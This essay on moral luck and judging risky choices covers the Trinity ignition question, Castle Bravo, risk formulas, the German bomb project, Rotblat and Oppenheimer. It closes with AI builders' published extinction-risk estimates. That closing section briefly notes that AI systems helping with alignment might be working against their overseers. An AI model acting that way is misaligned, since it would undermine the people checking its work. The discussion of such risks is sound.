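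The science writer Philip Ball notes in Nautilus that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Later writers also changed the claim. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley presented Compton's limit as the actual probability of disaster, and Horgan's article gives the number as one in three million. Compton may have named such a limit, but the evidence is one magazine article published 14 years after the test, so we should not treat the number as a finding of the Manhattan Project.

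If Compton did name a limit of three in a million, it was less cautious than it sounds. Kent judges small risks of catastrophe by the expected number of deaths. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later. Kent argues that the scientists involved should not set such limits by their own standards. He would prefer general agreement on acceptable risks in advance, after a debate led by people with no stake in the experiment. Compton had a large stake, since he was helping to build the bomb and feared that Germany would get one first.

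Very few people had any say. The physicists at Berkeley discussed the danger and Oppenheimer told Compton, but Bethe believed that Compton never saw the calculations that had reassured everyone else. In The Hastings Center's *Oppenheimer's Nuclear Value Judgment Wasn't the First*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno argues that deciding how much evidence was enough was a moral choice as well as a scientific one, and observes that nobody asked the planet's inhabitants for permission. Nor had anyone asked the people of Chicago when Compton's laboratory tested the first nuclear reactor there in 1942. Wartime secrecy ruled out a public debate, but the project could still have asked a few trusted outside physicists to look for mistakes.

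### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the bomb's designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses readily, but expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. The fast neutrons inside the bomb split the lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium and a far larger explosion.

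Fallout reached inhabited islands, including Rongelap Atoll, and a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members developed acute radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the people it had evacuated had no burns and were well. The Future of Life Institute's *experiment in annihilation* calls this false. Within about a week of the test, officials were organising a secret medical study of the irradiated islanders. The fallout hit Rongelap particularly badly, and the atoll had no inhabitants in 2021.

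Bravo's designers, like those who had considered ignition before Trinity, were expert physicists who knew that the stakes were high. But the designers wanted the likeliest yield, so leaving out one reaction was enough to make their answer badly wrong. The ignition report only had to establish whether energy losses exceeded gains, and where data were lacking it deliberately used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. It could therefore be wrong about a good deal and still reach the right conclusion.

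They could also have overlooked a reaction, but Bethe had a partial check against that. The common elements of air and water are also common in stars, where they have been much hotter than a bomb could make them. If these elements reacted readily at such temperatures, stars would have used them up or would release far more energy than they do. Bethe considered this only supporting evidence, because physicists' beliefs about temperatures inside stars were partly theoretical. Bravo's designers had no comparable check on lithium-7.

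If the wind had carried all of Bravo's fallout over empty ocean, the result would have been good, but the designers' prediction would have been just as wrong, and few people outside the weapons laboratories would remember it. To show that the Trinity physicists were in a better position, we need reasons that were available before their test.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

In 1976 Bethe answered Dudley's article by writing that ignition of the atmosphere "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right, but the physicists of 1945 could not be quite so sure that they had understood the atmosphere. When Bethe reassured a Senate committee after the bomb had been built, Time quoted him as saying only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller wrote to a colleague in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with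 a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions in July had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

Ord and colleagues explain how to allow for such doubts. A risk assessment gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The overall probability also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

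Suppose the estimated risk of a disaster is one in a billion. We think there is one chance in a thousand that the argument behind the estimate is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of disaster. The risk of a disaster with a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. If the disaster happened, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the argument.

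These numbers are illustrative, but one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. Some published risk estimates therefore look too precise to be useful. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that confident of having made no mistake.

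We can apply the formula to Compton's supposed limit of three in a million. If the argument against ignition was sound, the risk was zero. If there was one chance in a thousand that it was flawed, the total risk would stay below the limit only if the chance of ignition given a flaw was below 0.3 percent. It may well have been, because ignition required a large error in the dangerous direction that Bethe's comparison with stars had also failed to reveal. Independent arguments help because a mistake in one is unlikely to be repeated in the others. But there is no sign that anyone made this estimate before the test.

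One objection is that a flawed argument might overstate a risk as easily as understate it. That is true in general, but a risk calculated as zero or one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so doubts about the calculation can only push it up. Another objection is that we could never prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the formula might seem to forbid everything. Ord and colleagues reply that because there is no plausible way for a pencil to cause a catastrophe, refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. The correction matters less when the stated risk is already high, as it is with AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

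### What survival shows

Suppose we know nothing about the physics of a test and think it equally likely that the risk of disaster is 1 percent or 50 percent. The test goes ahead and we survive. Survival had a probability of 0.99 if the risk was low and 0.50 if it was high, so the probability that the risk was low is now 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50), or about 66 percent, up from 50 percent. If we had to repeat the test, we would still put the chance of disaster at about 17 percent. The lucky laboratory's success would provide only this much evidence against a critic's suspicion that its real risk had been 50 percent.

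Survival is even less useful for telling small risks apart. If we had thought a 1 percent risk and Compton's three in a million equally likely, one survival would raise the probability of the smaller risk from 50 percent to about 50.3 percent. So Trinity's failure to ignite the air is almost no evidence that the test met his limit.

A long run of survivals is much better evidence, provided that each test is a fresh trial. After ten survivals, the odds in the first example would be more than 900 to 1 in favour of the low risk. Larger explosions are even better evidence. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the one at Trinity, and the atmosphere did not ignite. That is excellent evidence that Trinity was safe, but nobody had it in 1945.

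Some philosophers and scientists doubt that survival counts as evidence when the alternative would have left nobody to observe it. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised this problem for the safety case of a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. The safety case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. But even if such collisions often destroyed planets, any remaining observers would live on a planet that had been spared, and would have much the same evidence as we do. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that the collider had by then been running for five years with this gap in its safety argument.

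Bostrom, Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg published "Anthropic shadow", a paper on the general problem, in 2010. The shadow is the part of possible history that nobody could live to see. Turchin (2022) argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that because of this shadow, humanity may underestimate how often natural catastrophes occur, and that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so even a small human action could trigger it. The EA Forum's *anthropic shadow* page lists several critics of the idea. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record is not biased in this way.

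A smaller example makes the case against the shadow easier to see. Two hundred patients have an operation under general anaesthetic, half of them at a hospital where 1 percent die and half at one where 50 percent do. None of them knows which hospital they are in. About 149 wake up, 99 of them at the safer hospital, so a patient who wakes should be about 66 percent confident of being there. Waking is evidence of being at the safer hospital because more patients survive there, even though no patient could have woken up to discover that they had died.

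Defenders of the shadow can reply that the patients existed before their operations and could have worked out these odds in advance, whereas nobody was waiting to see whether the early Earth would survive. Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that the Earth was fairly safe. But Trinity is more like the operation, at least for people who were alive in July 1945, so they could count their survival as evidence. That evidence was so weak that the dispute makes little difference to how we should judge the physicists.

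### How careful the physicists were

The best evidence of their care is that they raised the danger themselves, three years before the test, and investigated it. Oppenheimer reported it to his superior while it still looked alarming. Bethe checked Teller's idea independently and found unjustified assumptions in it. Teller then gave the problem to Konopinski, whose work Bethe considered much better than his own, and according to Bethe this settled the matter before the test. They would deserve credit for all this even if they had missed something and the atmosphere had ignited.

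The physicists went ahead without measuring how readily nitrogen fuses, although Compton remembered agreeing that they needed more experiments. The surviving detailed report dates from after the test, so it is weaker evidence of what they had established beforehand. Not everyone had been convinced, either. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets at Trinity on whether the atmosphere would ignite, and when the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that it had. Bethe said the possibility never crossed his mind during the test, and he worried only that the bomb might not go off properly.

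The physicists were much less careful about fallout than about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The explosion spread radioactive material over a large part of New Mexico, and the scientists and soldiers running the test had paid little attention to what it might do to people living there. Studies decades later suggested that it had probably caused several hundred cancers. The physicists deserve credit for how they handled the ignition risk, apart from the secrecy and the missing measurements, but not for the test as a whole.

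## The race against a German bomb and the changing verdicts on its builders

How the physicists at Trinity handled the danger of igniting the air is a separate question from whether they should have been building a bomb at all. For many of them, that depended on Germany. Otto Hahn and his colleagues had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would turn it into a weapon first. They were right that Germany had begun to study fission weapons, but it never came close to building one. By the time the Allies knew this, their own bomb was nearly ready.

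### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939, three Hungarian refugees, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939), Einstein wrote that physicists would almost certainly soon achieve a chain reaction in uranium. He thought it conceivable, though much less certain, that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs, one of which, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He also wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of von Weizsäcker, a senior German official, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Roosevelt did not receive the letter until October, after Germany had invaded Poland.

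Einstein did not ask Roosevelt to build a bomb. He suggested that somebody should keep the government in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help to find money for experiments. In later years he described the letter in stronger terms. After visiting him in 1954, the chemist Linus Pauling wrote in his diary that Einstein had called signing it the "one great mistake" of his life, because it recommended making atom bombs. The Israeli website Madan reports that Einstein added a partial excuse, the danger that the Germans would make them. He had told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail, as 19FortyFive recounts. (Another famous expression of regret, which begins "If only I had known", is a misquotation according to Today in Science History.)

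These remarks can be reconciled, because Einstein seems to have thought the letter was a mistake in that it turned out badly, but a reasonable choice given what he knew. In *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project* (1952), an essay for a Japanese magazine, he wrote that he had known how dangerous a successful bomb would be for humanity, but had seen no other way out because the Germans might well succeed. He also defended the use of force against Nazi Germany in letters to a Japanese correspondent, which DW quotes.

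Historical research supports him on the second point. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, used the costs and timetable of the Manhattan Project to estimate what Germany could have done. They think it had a very small chance of building a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started a large, well-organised project by about mid-1940. Nobody writing in August 1939 could have known that Germany would not start one. Einstein's regret therefore resembles that of the lorry driver in Williams's example, although the driver had no idea he was about to harm anyone and Einstein knew he might be helping to create a terrible weapon.

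### What the Allies learned about Germany

The leaders of the Manhattan Project assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of its government and industry. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes the view that any other assumption would have been "unsound and dangerous". An unnecessary project would waste money and labour, but the Allies might lose the war if Germany had a bomb and they had nothing to deter its use. Even a small chance of a German bomb was therefore a strong reason to continue, though that reason weakened as the evidence improved and Germany came closer to defeat.

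Some evidence was available to anyone who read physics journals. Popp and colleagues point out that German scientists published about 500 wartime papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by people whom any serious bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist on the British project, surveyed this literature for the first few years of the war and found it reassuring. In March 1944 Oppenheimer told a security officer that a German paper, taken at face value, suggested the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might be meant to deceive. Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated such papers as proof.

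The US Army set up the Alsos mission in 1943 to follow the advancing troops and find out what German scientists had done. Documents it captured when Strasbourg fell in November 1944, eight months before the Trinity test, showed that Germany had no atomic weapons and was well behind even in reactor research. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, quotes the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, on these findings.

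The Manhattan Project continued regardless. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 it had become too big and expensive for anyone to consider stopping, and the war against Japan was still going on. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, says the project's aim had gradually shifted from a deterrent against Germany to a weapon for first use against Japan. He thinks this shift, rather than a change of heart, explains why Szilard and others supported the work early on and opposed it later.

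The bomb's builders could therefore have been justified in 1942 and not in 1945, without any of them becoming less careful or well-meaning. People who take a great risk to forestall a rival ought to find out how far the rival has got, and to reconsider once they know. The same holds for an AI company that gives a competitor's progress as its reason for hurrying. The Alsos mission was a serious attempt to find out how far Germany had got, but there is little sign that the bomb project's leaders reconsidered when they learned the answer.

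### The physicist who left and those who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, did reconsider. He had started working on the bomb in Liverpool after Germany overran Poland, because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. He arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944. That March, over dinner at the house where Rotblat was staying, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, Rotblat recalls feeling that this betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousands every day.

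He told the story again in 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. In that version, Groves said only that subduing the Russians was one purpose of the project. Rotblat admitted that he could not vouch for the exact words, and the remark was not why he left. He stayed for months afterwards because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. In October 1944 his friend James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, told him of intelligence that Germany was not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)* describes him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

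His departure had no chance of influencing his colleagues. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that it was mostly invention, but the head of intelligence still forbade him to tell anybody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

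Rotblat learned why other scientists had stayed through conversations, some before he asked to leave and others much later. The most common reason was curiosity, since they wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they joined any debate about using the bomb. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let other people decide what to do with their work. This is one man's account, written 40 years later, of people he disagreed with. Erwin (1994) is kinder to them, and writes that some who had at first feared the project would fail came to dread that it would succeed when the work continued after Germany's surrender.

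Rotblat was also lucky in his circumstances. He lived in a house where Groves came to dinner, Niels Bohr visited his room and talked about a future arms race, and Chadwick gave him news that most people at Los Alamos did not hear until much later. We cannot blame his colleagues for failing to act in December 1944 on information they did not have. But everyone knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and anyone who had joined only because of Germany needed a new reason to stay. Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason, but curiosity was a poor one, given what the experiment was for. Rotblat did not claim to be a better person than those who stayed, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

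Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck proposed demonstrating it on an uninhabited island first. In July about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition arguing that the United States should not use the bomb before giving Japan a chance to surrender. Neither document reached President Harry Truman. Erwin says that Groves sent the petition by a route that ensured it would arrive after Truman had left for the Potsdam conference, while other accounts say that Groves locked it in a safe. Ryan Dahn argues in *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer?* (Physics Today, 2023) that the petition would have made no difference, because the government had always intended to use the bomb once it was ready. The signatories deserve the same credit whether or not he is right. Szilard did not think the petition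 absolved him, and in 1949 he published a story in which he stands trial as a war criminal.

### The Germans at Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946 the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. On the evening of 6 August the prisoners learned that an atomic bomb had fallen on Hiroshima. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, Hahn said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths, because his discovery of fission had made the bomb possible. He had done nothing wrong in making that discovery, so his reaction is a very clear example of agent-regret.

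Most of the others tried to explain why Germany had no bomb. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son whom Einstein had mentioned to Roosevelt, suggested that the physicists had not wanted to build one "on principle". Hahn replied, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed." The same evening, Weizsäcker also said that they had been working too slowly to finish during the war and that they had all thought it could not be done in time. Erich Bagge reminded him of a meeting in September 1939 at which leading physicists had insisted that the work must go ahead. Bagge later told another prisoner privately that the claim about principle was absurd, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker but was not true of all of them.

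Werner Heisenberg, the group's leading theorist, gave a mixture of reasons. He said they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers, that the state did not trust them enough to listen, and that at the bottom of his heart he was glad to be building a reactor and not a bomb. By the next day, Weizsäcker predicted that history would credit the Germans with developing a peaceful reactor under Hitler while the Americans and British made a ghastly weapon. But the German reactor never sustained a chain reaction because it contained too little uranium, as DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* explains.

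Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* calls the moral explanation for Germany's failure to build a bomb self-serving. That explanation spread widely in the 1950s through a book by the journalist Robert Jungk, who implied that Heisenberg had held the project back for moral reasons. Jungk quoted a letter from Heisenberg but left out sentences in which Heisenberg backed away from that claim.

Germany failed to build a bomb partly because it lacked the resources. Popp and colleagues estimate that enriching uranium for a bomb, which took about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labour, was beyond Germany's means. The whole German programme cost about 10 million marks. At the 1940 exchange rate, that was $4 million, or one five-hundredth of what the Americans spent.

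But the first step needed hardly any resources. In the spring of 1940, Peierls and Otto Frisch took only a few days in Birmingham to work out that a uranium bomb was feasible and roughly how it would function. Both men had learned physics from many of the same teachers as the Germans. Nobody in the German project produced anything similar. Heisenberg devoted half a page of a 42-page report on reactors to a nuclear explosive, and apparently had not tried to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. Popp and colleagues conclude that the German bomb project never began, and so did not fail.

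Popp and colleagues disagree with Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject. Walker thinks whether the Germans tried to build a bomb depends on what we mean by trying. The Nazi state did not try, since it never made the enormous industrial effort that a bomb required. But he argues that the scientists did try, if trying means making as much progress as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues deny that the scientists worked that hard. The missing calculation is good evidence for their view, but it doesn't explain why nobody made the calculation. The physicists might have misunderstood the problem, or lacked interest because their assigned task was a reactor, or preferred not to give a brutal regime any ideas. Popp and colleagues mention the last possibility and say we will never know.

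How much credit the Germans deserve depends on which of these explanations is true. A physicist who wanted to give Hitler a bomb deserves no credit for failing, whether he got the physics wrong or could not get the money, just as Hartman's assassin deserves none when a bird stops her bullet. A physicist who saw how to proceed and kept quiet would deserve a great deal, even if another German group had then built the bomb without him.

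The recordings do not establish that any of the ten did this. Heisenberg's relief is to his credit if it was sincere, but it is easier to be relieved that nobody demanded a bomb than to refuse to build one. He and Weizsäcker were speaking after Hiroshima, when they had good reason to prefer a moral explanation of their failure to a humiliating one. On this evidence they deserve no credit for not causing harm. They chose to study uranium for the Nazi state knowing that it might lead to a bomb, and their failure to build one does not excuse that choice.

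The two projects were not morally equivalent, even though patriotism, curiosity and the wish to be first influenced scientists on both sides. Heisenberg acknowledged this at Farm Hall, saying that it was different for the British and Americans, who considered Hitler a criminal. He also said that if the Germans had dropped an atomic bomb, they would certainly have faced execution as war criminals. Walther Gerlach, who ran the German project at the end of the war, thought that a weapon that could win the war would have put Germany in the right.

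In CounterPunch's *Oppenheimer, War Criminal*, Seiji Yamada, a physician born in Hiroshima, doubts that even scientists on the losing side would have been punished for their work. His example is Wernher von Braun, who led the development of Germany's V-2 rocket. About 20,000 forced labourers and concentration camp prisoners died in the programme. The Americans took von Braun to the United States and eventually put him in charge of their army's rockets. His treatment seems to have depended mainly on how useful he was, and it is almost no evidence of how much blame he deserved.

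### What changed the verdict on Oppenheimer

The American public first heard of Oppenheimer in August 1945, as the man whose laboratory had built the bomb that seemed to have ended the war. Dahn notes that newspaper articles and the government's official account described the physicists in much more detail than the chemists and engineers. The praise depended on the result. If Japan had surrendered in June, Oppenheimer would have shown the same skill, but he might have had to help justify the project's $2 billion cost to Congress.

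He judged himself more harshly. On 25 October 1945 he told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands, which infuriated the president, who considered the decision to use the bomb his own. In 1948 he wrote that "the physicists have known sin". The result had again made the difference, since the bombs had killed at least 110,000 people and he had learned nothing new about what he had done. He never said explicitly that he regretted his wartime work. In *Oppenheimer*, the ethicists Sand and Jongsma ask whether his remorse was fitting and point out that his degree of responsibility does not completely settle the question. A person can feel genuine remorse without good reason, or fail to feel it when they should.

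In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing at which Teller testified against him. He had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and his enemies used his left-wing associations of the 1930s to discredit him. The army had known about most of these when it put him in charge of Los Alamos. The main changes since then were that the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949 and that those judging him now found such associations far more alarming. The Commission was deciding whether to trust him with secrets and did not condemn him for building the atomic bomb, so its decision did not reverse the verdict of 1945.

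Nine years later the same Commission gave Oppenheimer the Enrico Fermi Award, its highest honour, and President Lyndon Johnson presented it to him. By then different people were in charge and the fear of communists in government had faded, but no important new facts about his conduct had come to light. The Commission did not restore his clearance, and it still officially considered him a security risk.

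In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the 1954 decision on the grounds that the Commission had broken its own rules. New facts did matter this time, but they were mostly about his judges. Historians had shown how unfair the hearing was. For example, the FBI had listened in on his conversations with his lawyers. Someone could agree with Granholm and still think that Oppenheimer had been a security risk, or that he should never have built the bomb.

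In 1994 a retired Soviet spymaster, Pavel Sudoplatov, alleged in a book that Oppenheimer, Bohr, Szilard and others had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. If true, this would have justified a different verdict on Oppenheimer, but Erwin reports that the book offered no proof and that historians dismissed the story as hearsay full of mistakes. This is the only episode in the history of Oppenheimer's reputation that depended mainly on what he had done.

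Opinions of the bombing of Japan have changed over time, and opinions of Oppenheimer have changed with them. In *Fallout*, Boyer (1998) describes waves of nuclear fear in American culture after Hiroshima, around 1960 and in the early 1980s. He also describes the 1995 dispute over the Smithsonian Institution's plan to exhibit the *Enola Gay*, the plane that bombed Hiroshima. Veterans' groups and politicians objected to showing the victims' suffering and including historians' doubts about Truman's reasons for the bombing. The dispute was largely about how Americans ought to remember the bombing, which new documents alone could not settle.

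Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* revived the argument over the bombings in 2023. Defenders say the bomb ended a war that was killing huge numbers of people, and that an invasion of Japan would have killed many more. They point out that Japan's leaders were still divided after Nagasaki, until the emperor intervened. Sand and Jongsma report that few philosophers now defend the bombings. Many commentators think Japan might have surrendered earlier if the Americans had promised the emperor immunity. Yamada considers the bombing a crime whatever it achieved, because nearly everybody in Hiroshima was a civilian and the United States had signed an 1899 treaty prohibiting attacks on undefended towns.

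The defenders and critics disagree partly about what would have happened without the bombings, and evidence from Japanese archives can help answer that. They also disagree about whether saving more lives could ever justify deliberately killing civilians, and anyone who thinks it could not can judge the bombings without that evidence.

Neither argument settles how much Oppenheimer is to blame. Dahn observes that people usually blame bombings on the leaders who order them, and that hardly anyone blames the inventors of the firebombs that destroyed Tokyo. But Oppenheimer also advised the government on how to use the bomb. In June 1945, he and three other scientists wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wrote that scientists had no special competence to solve the political and military problems the bomb raised, which is hard to reconcile with such definite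 advice. That advice is better evidence of fault than the death toll, because it shows what he recommended when he could still have recommended something else.

### Why people remember Oppenheimer and not Rotblat

*The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities*, a physicist's article in Scientific American, expresses astonishment that so few people, even in physics, have heard of Rotblat. People remember Oppenheimer as a tragic hero who struggled with his conscience, although Rotblat acted on his. Rotblat spent the rest of his life working against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, the organisation of scientists he helped found.

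The difference in fame owes a lot to results. Oppenheimer's laboratory produced an explosion that everybody heard about, while Rotblat's departure changed nothing visibly. Rotblat must also be less famous because he was ordered to keep his reasons secret and was reluctant to discuss them until an editor pressed him to write his 1985 essay. Dahn suggests that Oppenheimer fascinates people because they expect scientists to be unusually moral, and his eloquent doubts let them go on believing it. If so, Oppenheimer gained a reputation for conscience partly by regretting something that Rotblat had declined to finish. Still, many people who know Oppenheimer's name think badly of him. Rotblat is the more instructive example of good judgment under uncertainty, because he had decided what would justify the work and stopped when that justification no longer applied.

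### Results that are still arriving

Sand and Jongsma argue that judging Oppenheimer by Hiroshima and Nagasaki alone arbitrarily ignores the effects of nuclear weapons after 1945. The bombings may have frightened later leaders out of using such weapons again, and the bomb may have prevented a war in Europe between the Soviet Union and the West. They call both ideas speculative. If either is true, the builders' work may have saved far more people than it killed, though a nuclear war next year would discredit that defence.

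Scholars disagree about how much luck has helped prevent nuclear war. In *The Missiles of 1962*, Katzenstein (2025) writes that experts in the late 1940s would have been astonished to learn that nobody would use nuclear weapons in war for the next eighty years. Some scholars credit rational leaders. The economist Thomas Schelling believed that decisions, not accidents, cause nuclear wars, and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 he told the film director Stanley Kubrick that he could think of no plausible way for one to start. Katzenstein argues instead that the crisis ended peacefully partly because base commanders and submarine captains stopped malfunctions and mistakes from escalating, and that the many close calls since 1945 make luck a major part of the explanation. He thinks Kennedy and Khrushchev were brought together by their shared dread of a war that neither intended.

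The statistician Nate Silver puts the risk of a large nuclear war at about 0.35 percent a year, an estimate that Katzenstein cites and finds not unreasonable. If that had been the risk every year since 1945, the chance of avoiding such a war for 80 years would have been 0.9965⁸⁰, or about 76 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would still have been about 20 percent. The absence of such a war is therefore some evidence against the higher figure, but far from conclusive. At Silver's rate, the chance of at least one large nuclear war in the next 200 years is about 50 percent.

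This is a problem for anyone who thinks results affect how much blame people deserve. If every result counts, how much blame Oppenheimer deserves may still depend on what a submarine captain who has not yet been born will do. Nagel's claim that the result determines what a person has done would mean that nobody yet knows what the Manhattan Project scientists did. We could stop counting results after some date, but a verdict reached in September 1945 would differ from one reached in October 1962, and there is no special reason to choose either date.

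A better reply is to count only results that the builders could foresee, as Hartman's conditions for fair blame suggest. This would exclude many distant accidents but not a nuclear war, because Bohr was warning people at Los Alamos about an arms race in 1944, and the Franck Report predicted one before the bomb had been used on anyone. Another reply is to exclude results that follow from other people's later free decisions. This would excuse the physicists from the deaths of 1945 as well as any future ones, because Truman's decision to use the bomb came between their work and Hiroshima.

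Judging the Manhattan Project by its results also requires comparing them with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe, however much time passes. Physicists somewhere would probably have built an atomic bomb eventually, so the project may mainly have determined when the bomb appeared and who had it first. Its full effect is the difference between our history and one in which the bomb arrived later, perhaps in peacetime or in Stalin's hands.

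People who judge only the choice can reach a verdict sooner, though they may have to revise it when new documents appear. They need to know what the physicists believed about Germany and when, what they could have found out, and what they advised while their advice might still have mattered. Another nuclear war would make the advice of June 1945 far more regrettable, but it would not show that Oppenheimer knew more when he gave it.

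## What AI builders knew when they chose

Historians had to work out what the wartime physicists believed from memoirs, captured papers and secret recordings. AI builders have published much of what they think about the danger, often on the day they started or left a job. These statements are valuable evidence because the builders made them before they knew how things would turn out.

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability and did not explain why they were building the technology themselves. Later statements, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, are more specific.

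### A double-digit risk and no adequate plan

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying humanity's whole future in double digits. He thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would cause human extinction or play an important part in it, and that everyone who chose to work there should face this.

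He also thought that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote plainly that the existing plan was "to either get lucky" or to have AI systems solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that controlling superintelligence turned out not to require major scientific advances. Otherwise, weaker AI systems would have to make those advances quickly, while people struggled to check their work and some of the systems might be working against them.

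Carlsmith became a lead author of *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and call Anthropic's decision to build it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, they would rather have developers who care about safety among the leaders. They admit that training is "far from perfect", so any version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values, and that parts of their approach may look "deeply wrong in retrospect".

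On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

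Two people still at Anthropic confirmed much of this the same night, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that extinction or something about as bad could happen within a few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried.

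Coxon's accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but never fake. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he expected competition to force companies to cut corners. His testimony is therefore good evidence of what his colleagues believed and feared, but it is no evidence of any particular lapse.

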